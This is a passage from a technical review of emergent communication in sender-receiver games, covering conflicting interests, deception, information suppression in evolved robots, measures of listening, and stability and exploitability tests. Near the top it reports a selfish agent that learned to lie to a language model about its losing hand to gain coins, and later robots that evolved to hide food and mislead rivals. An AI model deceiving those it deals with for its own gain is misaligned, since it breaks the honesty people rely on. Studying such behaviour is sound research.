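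The honesty also disappeared when an agent could gain by lying. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a fixed language model that acted on what the agent told it. The agent sometimes claimed that its losing hand was the winning one, and the model let it have more of the coins.

Talk can be valuable even between agents whose goals conflict sharply, if they face a shared risk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models, not trained on the game, buy materials from a limited common supply. If they tried to buy more than the supply, both earned nothing. Talking first raised their joint reward from 18 to 63 per cent of the best possible under the greatest conflict, and from 57 to 87 per cent when their goals were fully compatible. Talk was no less valuable under conflict here because about four in five of the silent high-conflict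 rounds left both agents with nothing. One agent could still have lost from talking, since these figures measure only joint reward.

### When the sender would have been better off silent

Noukhovitch and colleagues also ran the guessing game with real numbers in place of the sender's tokens. With targets 120° or 150° apart, the receiver in the best runs guessed close to its own target. The sender's loss was therefore close to the full angle between the targets, well above the 90° it would have lost without communication. Total loss was still much lower than with tokens, so the results were excellent by that measure.

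The receiver learned to read this information from the numbers, although the sender had no interest in giving it away. Work on animal signals distinguishes *communication*, which benefits both parties, from *manipulation*, in which either the sender or the receiver exploits the other.

Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore require that both agents benefit. In the guessing game, this means that each must lose less than 90°. Their criterion for choosing between training settings, the sum of the squared losses, favours even splits. If the targets are *b* apart and the guess lies between them, *x* from the sender's target, this sum is

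*x*² + (*b* − *x*)² = 2(*x* − *b*/2)² + *b*²/2,

which is smallest when the guess is halfway. The table gives some possible average losses for targets 120° apart.

| Outcome | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares | Do both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silence | 90° | 90° | 180 | 16,200 | – |
| receiver hits its own target | 0° | 120° | 120 | 14,400 | no |
| vague compromise | 80° | 80° | 160 | 12,800 | yes |
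| exact compromise | 60° | 60° | 120 | 7,200 | yes |

The plain sum of the agents' losses ranks exploitation equal to an exact compromise and above a vague one. The sum of squared losses ranks both compromises above exploitation. But it still ranks exploitation above silence, even though exploitation leaves the sender worse off, so it can't replace checking each agent's own loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the sum of squares a heuristic and recommend making that check separately.

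An outcome can pass the check and still be very lopsided. If the targets are 60° apart and the receiver hits its own, the sender's loss is 60°. The sender still does better than it would without communication, but the receiver gets everything they disagreed about. The letter game is just as lopsided when the professor leaves the recruiter only a small margin.

Real-valued messages don't always favour the receiver. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender's network produce the logarithm of the bell curve's variance instead of the variance, manipulation became much rarer and the two agents' losses became more even, including at 120°. Both versions can describe the same bell curves, so the change affected only how easily the sender learned. The receivers had probably been taking advantage of senders that learned badly.

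The even splits may not be stable either. A receiver that could work out its own target from the messages would do better by guessing that target than by choosing a halfway point. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that their agents generally did not converge on fixed policies.

### Robots that hid their food

A sender that gives information away by accident may eventually learn to stop. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, observed this in simulated robots that evolved over 500 generations. Each robot's behaviour depended on 33 artificial genes, and the 20 per cent of robots with the best individual scores passed theirs on to the next generation, with random mutations.

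Groups of ten robots searched for food in a square arena, three metres on each side. The arena also held a poison source that looked the same from a distance. A robot gained a point for every moment near the food and lost one for every moment near the poison. It could also flash a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked being pushed away.

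In one version, the robots flashed at random and couldn't control it. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more of the light came from around the food, and other robots evolved to move towards the light. The light had become a useful cue even though no robot had evolved to signal.

In the other version, the flashing could evolve too. Mitri and colleagues measured how well the direction of the light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, then fell sharply over the next 30 generations as the robots evolved to flash less near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never flashed near food.

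But the information never fell to zero, and on average the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues explain that hiding food matters less as the other robots pay less attention to the light. Once the light carries little information, a robot that flashes near food loses little, so selection no longer removes the behaviour. About 11 per cent of the robots still flashed more than half the time they were near food.

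Random mutation helps maintain this variety, so Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth for the second half of the experiment. The robots flashed a third less often near food, but the light was just as informative because more of them were at the food.

An earlier robot experiment by Floreano and colleagues showed both helpful and misleading signalling. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* reports that robots able to communicate by light foraged better, while *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites 2007 work in which robots competing for food came to mislead their rivals.

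An agent sometimes has to reveal information to get it. In the pursuit game in *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2025), a pursuer can communicate to find out where its target is, but doing so reveals its own position and exposes it to attack. The pursuer uses reinforcement learning to learn when the information is worth the risk.

### Is anyone listening?

Most games lack the guessing game's clear baseline, so researchers look for statistical links between messages and behaviour. A common measure is the *mutual information* between two quantities *x* and *y*,

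Σ p(*x*, *y*) log [p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*))],

which is zero if knowing one reveals nothing about the other.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed how misleading this can be in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. In their experiments, two agents with different payoffs exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them.

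The messages seemed to announce what each agent was about to do. Lowe and colleagues then trained other pairs in which each agent received a random message instead of the real one, so the real messages could have no effect. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
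|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| random messages delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| no training of the message policy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| separate network for messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The link between an agent's messages and its actions was just as strong when nobody could receive the messages. It arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose both. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. The link almost vanished when agents used separate networks for messages and actions.

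The other agent ignored these accidental announcements, and the rewards were about the same whether or not the real messages arrived. A message added almost nothing to what an agent could already predict from the payoffs.

Switching the channel off after training is an unreliable test of whether agents use it, because a network may fail simply because it has never received a blank message. Lowe and colleagues recommend instead training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. But a higher reward doesn't guarantee that agents understand each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs earned the maximum reward while interpreting signals differently about half the time, and then couldn't adapt to new partners.

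A more direct approach is to change the message and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes. Lowe and colleagues' measure, the *causal influence of communication*, does this separately for each situation, which matters because a receiver may respond to the same message in different ways. For example, one agent might always announce its next move and the other pick the best reply, which depends on the payoffs. Averaged over many random games, every action follows every message equally often, so the mutual information between messages and actions is zero even though the receiver relies on the messages. When Lowe and colleagues applied their measure to the agents with random payoffs, it was at or near its minimum in 89 per cent of games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight.

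Lazaridou and Baroni describe high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for listening, but the calculation, as Lowe and colleagues write it, can give zero influence even when the receiver depends on the message completely. It weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that situation, and in Lewis's game a sender with a perfect code always sends the same message in a given state. Weighting all messages equally would give one bit.

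*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the message with one that the same sender wrote for a different example. This substitute is also less likely than a blank to confuse the receiver, because its form is familiar.

These tests can still miss a receiver that considers a message and decides to disregard it, as a sensible receiver often should when interests conflict. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also counts this as positive listening, but the receiver's actions don't show it.

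To detect sending and listening together, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, use the mutual information between the state and the receiver's action. If the receiver has no other source of information, this is above zero only when the sender's messages are informative and the receiver acts on them. They generated random games with three states, three messages and three actions, 1,500 for each level of common interest, and searched for equilibria that use information. They measured common interest by how far the two agents agree in ranking the actions in each state. The share of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few games had one even when the agents' rankings were exactly opposite. They constructed a simple example:

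| State | Action 1: sender, receiver | Action 2: sender, receiver | Action 3: sender, receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

In equilibrium, the sender sends A in state 1, B in state 3, and either one with equal probability in state 2. The receiver takes action 1 after A. After B, it takes action 2 two thirds of the time and action 3 otherwise. The receiver's actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

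Neither agent gains from this. The sender earns 3 on average and the receiver about 3.33, which is what they would earn if the sender said nothing and the receiver always chose action 1.

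## How is the stability of a learned strategy tested?

A training run ends with two policies, one for each agent. Researchers who call such a pair stable may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| training has stopped changing the policies | change in each policy over many rounds |
| neither agent gains by changing alone | deviation gain |
| the policies return after a small disturbance | local stability of the learning process |
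| the strategy survives newcomers | invasion by a rival strategy, or play with separately trained partners |

### Has training stopped?

Condorelli and Furlan use a test of this kind, ending a run once changes have stayed below 0.1 per cent for 10,000 rounds in a row. If such a test compares each round only with the one before, a slow drift can pass it. A change of 0.01 per cent per round, always in the same direction, adds up over that period to a change as large as the policy itself. Comparing the start and end of the 10,000 rounds would catch the drift but could miss a cycle. To study cycles, Calvano and colleagues recorded the last 500 updates in which the probability of some message changed by more than 0.2.

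Policies can also stop changing because the agents have stopped exploring. A recruiter that has stopped hiring can't discover that the letters have become honest, and because it always refuses, the professor has no reason to change the letters. Both policies stay as they are, although the recruiter could gain 1/3 by deviating.

Condorelli and Furlan reduce exploration to zero during their runs, so they also check how much an agent could gain by deviating from its learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues' sender never stops trying some random messages. They prove that if the sender's policy settles and the remaining randomness is small enough, the policy settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

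### How much could an agent gain by switching?

With σ and ρ as the policies of the sender and receiver, and *u*_S and *u*_R as their average payoffs, the deviation gains are:

- sender: max over σ′ of *u*_S(σ′, ρ) − *u*_S(σ, ρ)
- receiver: max over ρ′ of *u*_R(σ, ρ′) − *u*_R(σ, ρ)

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, sum all the agents' gains and treat the total, called NashConv, as a distance from equilibrium. For two players, they also call this total *exploitability*. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) instead defines exploitability as the average gain per player, so published exploitability values for the same pair of policies can differ by a factor of two. When goals diverge only partly, the separate gains are more useful than either figure because they show which agent has a reason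 to change.

In a small game, a program can calculate exactly how much each agent could gain by changing its strategy. For each state, it finds the message with the highest payoff for the sender, given the receiver's current policy. For each message, it finds the action with the highest payoff for the receiver, given the states in which the sender uses that message. Condorelli and Furlan's main game has six states, six messages and eleven actions, so this takes only 36 comparisons for the sender and 66 for the receiver.

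Most of Condorelli and Furlan's runs reached an exact equilibrium. At the few bias levels where they didn't, the average gain was at most about 0.00085, compared with a loss of 0.117 for the receiver under babbling. The researchers also report the largest probability that either policy gives to a choice that isn't a best response. This measure can reveal a mistake in a single state that hardly affects the average, but it also counts mistakes that barely reduce the payoff.

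### The recommendation letter

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, one of the professor's two main rules was to recommend every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones. The recruiter has four ways to respond:

- following the letters earns 1/3 − 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.033
- refusing everyone earns 0
- hiring everyone earns −0.333
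- hiring only the students without a recommendation earns −0.55 × 2/3 = −0.367

Following is the best response, so the recruiter's deviation gain is zero.

The professor earns 1/3 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.633. If it could secretly ignore its rule while the recruiter kept following the letters, it would recommend everyone and earn 1. Without commitment, it therefore gains 0.367 by deviating.

With commitment, the recruiter sees any new rule and responds to it, so a professor who switched to recommending everyone would earn nothing. If an indifferent recruiter hires, the professor's best option is to recommend half of the weak students, which raises the payoff by only 0.033, to 0.667. If an indifferent recruiter refuses, the professor cannot improve on recommending 45 per cent of the weak students, because the rate must be a multiple of 5 per cent.

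The next table repeats the calculation for other rules, assuming that the recruiter gives its best response and hires when indifferent.

| Weak students recommended | Recruiter's response | Professor's gain with commitment | Professor's gain without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | follows | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 45 per cent | follows | 0.033 | 0.367 |
| half | follows | 0 | 0.333 |
| all | refuses everyone | 0.667 | 0 |

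Without commitment, babbling (the last row) is the only rule in the table that the professor cannot gain by leaving. If the professor can commit, however, babbling is the rule they would gain the most by leaving.

An experimenter has to decide what the recruiter can see when the professor deviates. The recruiter in this experiment takes the announced rule as an input, so it responds to a new rule even if its policy is frozen. To test what the professor could gain without commitment, the experimenter would have to let the professor announce one rule and follow another.

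An outcome with a deviation gain of zero can also be sensitive to noise. Suppose the professor writes a fraction *e* of its letters at random and otherwise follows its rule. If the rule is to recommend half of the weak students, following the letters gives the recruiter a payoff of −*e*/6, so refusing everyone is better for any *e* above zero, and the professor's payoff drops from 0.667 to 0. If the rule is to recommend 45 per cent of them, the recruiter's payoff from following the letters is (0.1 − 0.6*e*)/3, which stays positive until one letter in six is random.

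A deviation can also have a large effect on the other agent even when the deviation gain is small. If the recruiter refuses everyone under the 45 per cent rule, it gains only 0.033, but the professor loses its entire payoff of 0.633.

### Training an opponent to find the gain

Large games have too many alternative policies to check each one, so researchers freeze one agent and train a new opponent against it. Standard reinforcement learning applies because the frozen agent doesn't change. In a sender and receiver game, they train a new sender against the frozen receiver, then a new receiver against the frozen sender. In each role, they subtract the original agent's reward from the new agent's.

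The result is a lower bound, because no opponent can earn more than a true best response, but a badly trained one can earn much less. Suppose a recruiter hires only after one particular string of ten binary symbols. A new professor that starts by sending random strings has a 38 per cent chance of missing it in its first 1,000 letters. In that case, it would have received no reward and would appear to have nothing to gain.

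In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested the method in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Leduc, a small poker game, the exact NashConv of random play is 4.74. Their trained opponents reached 4.72 using a table of stored estimates and 4.07 using a neural network. The method was about five million times slower than the exact calculation, so it makes sense only where that calculation is impossible.

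Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to beat particular chess and Go agents. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same agent after 100,000 steps or more. They think the opponent had nothing to learn from in those cases because it never won a game. In Go, the opponent learned to beat a strong agent by steering it into final positions that the agent wrongly judged to be wins. This kind of test can prove that a strategy has a weakness but not that it has none, since the opponent may be too weak to find one.

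*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) reports negative estimates for some two-player video games, although the true value cannot be negative. Including the agent's existing policy among the candidates would prevent negative estimates, except those caused by sampling error.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) adds that agents can be hard to exploit without being good at the game. For example, they could all play fixed moves and unite against any player who deviates. A simpler case is babbling, where the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them, so neither gains by changing strategy alone.

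### Does the pair recover from a disturbance?

Babbling in Lewis's game shows how an outcome can have zero deviation gains and still fall apart. Let *x* be the sender's probability of sending A in state 1 minus its probability of sending A in state 2. Let *y* be the receiver's probability of choosing action 1 after A minus its probability of choosing it after B. Each agent then earns 1/2 + *xy*/2 on average. If both adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises this payoff, with step size η, each step changes the differences to

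*x* + η*y* and *y* + η*x*.

When *x* = *y* = 0, nothing changes. But if chance makes both differences 0.01 and η is 0.1, both grow by 10 per cent per step and reach 0.97 after 48 steps, by which point the agents have learned an almost perfect code.

The general test uses a matrix to approximate the learning rule near the learned outcome, then checks whether any small disturbance grows. Calvano and colleagues do this for Q-learning and prove that their sender has zero probability of settling on a policy that fails the test. With neural networks, a researcher can instead add a little noise to the trained weights, resume training and see whether the old behaviour returns.

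Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, give a simpler criterion for a broad family of learning rules, including rules for agents that observe only their own payoffs. An equilibrium reliably attracts agents that start nearby if and only if it is *strict*, meaning that each agent's strategy is its only best response to the others' strategies. A signalling system in Lewis's game is strict. The professor's rule of recommending exactly half of the weak students does not lead to a strict equilibrium, because the recruiter loses nothing by refusing.

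Signalling equilibria often fail this criterion for a harmless reason. If the sender never uses some message, the receiver can change its response to that message without lowering its payoff. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, therefore study sets of strategies. They prove that a set is stable and attracting exactly when any agent that leaves it while the others stay gets a lower payoff.

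In the letter game without commitment, only the full set of strategies passes the test. If the recruiter refuses everyone, the professor gets the same payoff from any letter and can switch to honest ones without loss. Honest letters make it worthwhile for the recruiter to hire, which makes it worthwhile for the professor to exaggerate. The recruiter then does better by refusing everyone again.

Whether an outcome is stable also depends on how much the agents explore. Calvano and colleagues find that even a sender with the same goal as the receiver can abandon a fully honest code if it explores too much. Their game has 21 states, spaced 0.05 apart from 0 to 1. If the sender picks 10 per cent of its messages at random, the receiver allows for this by moving its action a tenth of the way towards 0.5. In state 0.05, the honest message then leads to the action 0.095, while the message for state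 0 leads to exactly 0.05, so the sender does better by exaggerating. If only 1 per cent of messages are random, the sender does better by being honest.

### Can a rival strategy invade?

*Evolutionary stability* is a test for a whole population in which successful strategies spread. Banerjee and Weibull (2000) define a strategy as evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and a better reply to every other best reply than that reply is to itself. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the payoff of strategy *x* against strategy *y*, then *x* passes if, for every other strategy *y*,

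- *u*(*x*, *x*) ≥ *u*(*y*, *x*), and
- *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*y*, *y*) whenever the first two payoffs are equal.

The second condition matters when newcomers do as well as everyone else against the existing population, because newcomers may do better against each other. In a sender-receiver game, each strategy needs a rule for each role.

Suppose everyone in Lewis's game babbles and earns 0.5. A newcomer that uses an informative code also earns 0.5 with a babbler, but two newcomers each earn 1 when paired, so their code can spread. If everyone uses an informative code, a newcomer with the opposite code earns 0 with them and dies out.

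*Neutral stability* is a weaker condition, requiring only that newcomers do no better than the existing population. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) shows that a population can meet this condition with an imperfect code. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and everyone sends A in states 1 and 2 and either B or C in state 3. Receivers interpret A as state 1 and both B and C as state 3, so the code works two thirds of the time. A newcomer that uses C for state 2 misunderstands the others whenever they use C for state 3, so it earns less than they do. If the population happened to stop using C, this newcomer could invade.

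When agents' goals partly conflict, a single strategy often fails these tests, so some economists test sets of outcomes instead. In *Evolutionary stability in games of communication*, Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993) find that if the parties have partial common interest, a set that resists entry never includes an outcome without communication. Partial common interest roughly means that both parties gain if the sender reveals at least which group of states the actual state belongs to. In *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity*, Blume (1996) gets a similar result for sets of equilibria that other equilibria cannot replace.

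A strategy can fail the stability test and still be common. In the High and Low game, members of an honest population earn 0.94 on average over the two roles, while a newcomer that always sends A but still follows others' messages earns 1. Even so, Huttegger and colleagues' small population spent more than half its time signalling honestly.

### Does the code work with a new partner?

Two agents trained together may fail with other partners. To test this with *cross-play*, researchers train several pairs separately, then match each sender with the receivers from the other pairs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) puts the scores in a grid, with the original pairs on the diagonal, and averages the rest. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also uses such a grid to identify which agents have compatible conventions.

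Arbitrary codes fail when a sender is matched with a receiver from a different pair, even if every original pair is in a strict equilibrium. With *n* equally likely states and *n* messages, each pair can learn a perfect code. If the codes are random, a sender and receiver from different pairs agree on only one state on average, so they succeed 1/*n* of the time, no better than guessing.

Agents paired with strangers can do worse than guessing when some states are more common than others. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of agents with shared goals to communicate five meanings of unequal frequency. The agents had 17 signals with five different costs, with one signal at the lowest cost and four at each of the others. Partners trained together scored 0.95, but agents from different pairs scored 0.24. A receiver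 that ignored the signals and always guessed the most common meaning would have scored 0.44.

Bullard and colleagues trained agents to treat signals with equal penalties as interchangeable, which raised the score between agents that had not trained together to 0.93. The agents used low-penalty signals for common meanings and high-penalty signals for rare ones, so separately trained pairs learned the same code. The method worked only when signals had different penalties and some meanings were more common than others. When signals had no penalty and all meanings were equally common, agents that had not trained together scored 0.20, which is chance for five meanings.

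When goals diverge, cross-play can hurt one agent and help the other. Suppose the professor follows the 45 per cent rule, but the recruiter comes from a pair with the opposite code, so it hires only the students without a recommendation. These students are all weak, so the recruiter loses 0.367 per student, while the professor still earns 0.367. A recruiter that sees the professor's rule avoids this mistake because it doesn't have to guess what the letters mean.

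Agents that already share a language can have the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is with a light. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat and coordinated well with itself. When paired with Gemini, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by giving up points to reveal the animal.

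### What a report on stability should include

A study with few runs, each with its own random seed, can miss rare outcomes. If 5 per cent of runs end differently from the rest, a study of ten runs has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels. Researchers should also report whether they left out any runs, because this can change the results. When Bullard and colleagues kept only their best ordinary pairs, the score with strangers rose from 0.24 to 0.57.

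Readers also need to know the full range of settings tried and how long the runs lasted. Condorelli and Furlan tried 25 combinations of learning rate and how quickly exploration was reduced. Runs took from about 200,000 to 3.2 million rounds to settle, depending on how quickly exploration was reduced, and more of them came close to equilibrium when it was reduced more slowly. Stopping every run after the same number of rounds could make slow learning look like instability.

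A study should report how much the agents still explored during testing, because a policy can be a best response when exploration is off but not when it is on. If the study estimates the gain from deviating, it should also report how long the fresh opponent trained, how many attempts it had and whether it could see an announced rule. The largest gain from any attempt is a better estimate than the average, provided that the researcher measures it again on new rounds, since the highest of several noisy scores would otherwise overstate the gain. Testing the same kind of opponent on a smaller game, where the largest possible gain is known, gives some idea of how much gain it fails to find.

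## Do the learned strategies settle, or keep changing?

Two studies of a Q-learning sender in almost the same version of the Crawford and Sobel game reach opposite conclusions. In simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, both agents' strategies stop changing, usually at or very close to a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues prove that their sender can't settle on any equilibrium once its goals differ enough from the receiver's. In their simulations, the sender keeps changing its messages, but both agents earn more than they would in the best equilibrium.

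In both studies, the receiver wants the action to equal the state and the sender wants it to exceed the state by the bias *b*, but the setups otherwise differ.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | learns by Q-learning, at the same rate as the sender | knows the sender's policy and gives its best response at once |
| States | 6, at steps of 0.2 | 21, at steps of 0.05 |
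| Receiver's actions | 11 | any number |
| Exploration | fades towards zero | about one message in 1,000 stays random |
| Result when goals diverge | at or near an equilibrium | a lasting cycle |

### When both agents learn

All of Condorelli and Furlan's main runs, at biases from 0 to 0.5, met their stopping rule. As the agents explore less, each one's choices become more predictable, which makes the other's estimates more accurate. Eventually both nearly always choose what they have learned is best, and their strategies stop changing.

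With six states, the interval reasoning from the Crawford and Sobel game gives these most informative equilibria:

| Bias | States that share a message | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.1, up to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 0.017 |
| above 0.15, up to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.037 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.067 |
| above 0.3 | all (babbling) | 0.117 |

At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next best one. Below 0.1, full honesty is also an equilibrium, but the agents reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they had already dropped to the three groups in the first row.

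Condorelli and Furlan suggest that play drops from one equilibrium to a less informative one when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between them. Averaged over all states, however, the sender is never nearly indifferent, because its loss in each equilibrium is the receiver's loss plus *b*². The gap between the first two rows is therefore 0.02 whatever the bias.

A better explanation is that the sender's incentive to be honest shrinks in state 0. With a bias of 0.14, a sender in that state wants the action 0.14. If it reports the state honestly, the receiver chooses 0 and the sender's loss is 0.020, while if it sends the next group's message, the receiver chooses 0.3 and the loss is 0.026. At a temperature of 0.02, a learner would pick the better of these two messages only 57 per cent of the time. The receiver would then lower its response to the second message from 0.3 to about 0.25,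 which a sender in state 0 prefers to 0. The sender would then stop using a separate message for state 0, even though the three-group equilibrium still exists.

The main pattern held when Condorelli and Furlan varied the game. With three messages, the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. With nine, they learned more slowly but reached much the same outcome. Two other loss functions gave similar results.

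In one variant, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than under babbling and the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan cannot explain this result. It can't be an exact equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore the messages and get its babbling payoff.

### When the receiver responds at once

Suppose the agents in Calvano and colleagues' game have identical goals and start by babbling, meaning that the sender uses all 21 messages equally often in every state and the receiver always chooses 0.5.

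Now suppose the sender happens to double its use of message A in state 0.2. The receiver's response to A falls from 0.5 to 0.486. In state 0.2, the sender's loss when it sends A drops from 0.090 to 0.082, so it sends A more often. In state 0.8, that loss rises to 0.098, so the sender uses other messages there. Both changes lower the receiver's response to A further, and A becomes a sign of low states.

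This process makes the messages highly informative, but it can stop short of full honesty. Calvano and colleagues prove that the outcomes where it can settle have three features:

- Each message covers an unbroken run of states.
- The middle state, 0.5, shares its messages with no other state.
- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one.

The third feature arises at the edge of a group. If a group of four states lies next to a group of two, the state in the larger group that borders the smaller one is equally far from the receiver's responses to the two groups' messages. Once the sender uses the smaller group's message in that state, even occasionally, the receiver's response to that message moves closer to the state. The sender then switches to that message permanently.

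With 21 states, in the worst outcome that meets all three conditions, the sender reveals 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 exactly. On each side of these, it groups two states, then three, then four at the edge. The receiver's loss is 0.0018, compared with 0.092 under babbling, so the agents get 98 per cent of the gain that full honesty would bring over babbling. This share ranged from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent in 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, and from 98.5 to 99.7 per cent in another 1,000 that started from full honesty, so even the honest starts lost some information. The guaranteed share approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

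### Why diverging goals produce a cycle

Full honesty stops being an equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. With 21 states, this threshold is 0.025. In every remaining equilibrium, some states share a message, so the sender has more messages than it needs. Calvano and colleagues show that these spare messages upset the equilibrium in one of two ways.

The sender might use two messages, A and B, for the same group of states. If chance makes B slightly more common in the higher states of the group, the receiver responds to B with a slightly higher action. This makes B more attractive relative to A in higher states, so the difference between the messages grows and the group splits.

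Alternatively, the sender might send the spare messages only in its random experiments. These experiments are equally likely in every state, so a spare message carries no information about the state and the receiver responds with 0.5. A sender whose state is about 0.5 − *b* then gets almost exactly the action it wants by sending a spare message.

In a simplified example, the bias is 0.1, and the sender uses message A for states up to 0.3 and message F for the rest. The receiver responds to A with 0.15 and to F with 0.675. Messages B to E are unused. At each step, the sender switches to the best available message in every state, taking up one unused message at a time. The receiver then adjusts. The real learner changes more gradually.

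| Change | A | B | C | D | E | F | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0–0.3 | – | – | – | – | 0.35–1 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0–0.2 | 0.25–0.45 | – | – | – | 0.5–1 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0–0.1 | 0.15–0.3 | 0.35–0.5 | – | – | 0.55–1 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.4–0.5 | – | 0.55–1 | 0.011 |
| 4 | – | 0–0.1 | 0.15–0.25 | 0.3–0.35 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.55–1 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.2–0.25 | 0.3–0.35 | 0.55–1 | 0.010 |

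At the start, a sender in state 0.4 wants 0.5. It gets 0.675 by sending F but 0.5 by sending B, so it switches to B, as do senders in nearby states. The receiver now responds to B with 0.35, which makes B attractive in states 0.15 and 0.2, where the sender had been using A. Meanwhile, senders in the middle states switch to another unused message, C.

By the fourth change, the sender no longer uses A, so the receiver starts responding to it with 0.5. By the fifth change, A has come to mean a state between 0.4 and 0.5. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". In their simulations, as in the table, the highest states stay grouped together while the messages for lower states keep changing.

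Both agents benefit because the sender distinguishes more groups of states than any equilibrium allows. The best equilibrium of this 21-state game has three groups, with losses of 0.025 for the receiver and 0.035 for the sender. After the fifth change, their losses are about 0.010 and 0.020. The sender exaggerates throughout, but the receiver allows for each exaggeration as soon as it appears. Calvano and colleagues also found in their simulations that both agents had higher average payoffs than in the best equilibrium. They conclude that a platform could do better by leaving its recommendations to a learning algorithm than by calculating the best equilibrium and playing it.

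Checking deviation gains would still reveal the instability. After the fourth change, the sender could gain about 0.005 on average by switching messages, roughly six times the largest average gain that Condorelli and Furlan report.

### Why longer exploration can help or hurt

When the agents share a goal, any change of strategy that raises one agent's payoff raises the other's equally. Huttegger and colleagues describe the same property in Lewis's game, where a population's average payoff rises as successful strategies spread. This rise rules out cycles, but a population can still get stuck at an outcome that only a larger change would improve.

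Calvano and colleagues' sender can get stuck in this way. While many of its messages are random, the receiver discounts them all, so the sender exaggerates and starts to group the most extreme states together. If exploration fades quickly, these groups remain, because they are also part of an equilibrium with little exploration. If exploration fades very slowly, the sender keeps trying alternatives after the receiver has mostly stopped discounting its messages, and nearly always learns to be fully honest.

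When goals diverged, very slow fading instead lowered the sender's final payoff. Calvano and colleagues found this in simulations and don't derive the reason. A likely reason is that the sender searches for messages that give it a high payoff under the receiver's current responses, and when goals diverge, these are often exaggerations. Each exaggeration helps the sender only until the receiver adjusts, and can leave the message less informative for both. A longer search would find more of these exaggerations.

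Calvano and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure whether the agents' goals diverge may want to reduce exploration faster than would be best if the agents shared goals.

Condorelli and Furlan found the opposite in simulations with diverging goals, where play came closer to the most informative equilibrium when exploration faded more slowly. The two results may be compatible, because Condorelli and Furlan's agents often did worse than in that equilibrium, while Calvano and colleagues' agents did better. More exploration could move both pairs of agents towards it. Because Calvano and colleagues rescale the payoffs, their comparison doesn't show whether slow fading pushes the sender's payoff below its level in the best equilibrium.

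### What happens to an abandoned message

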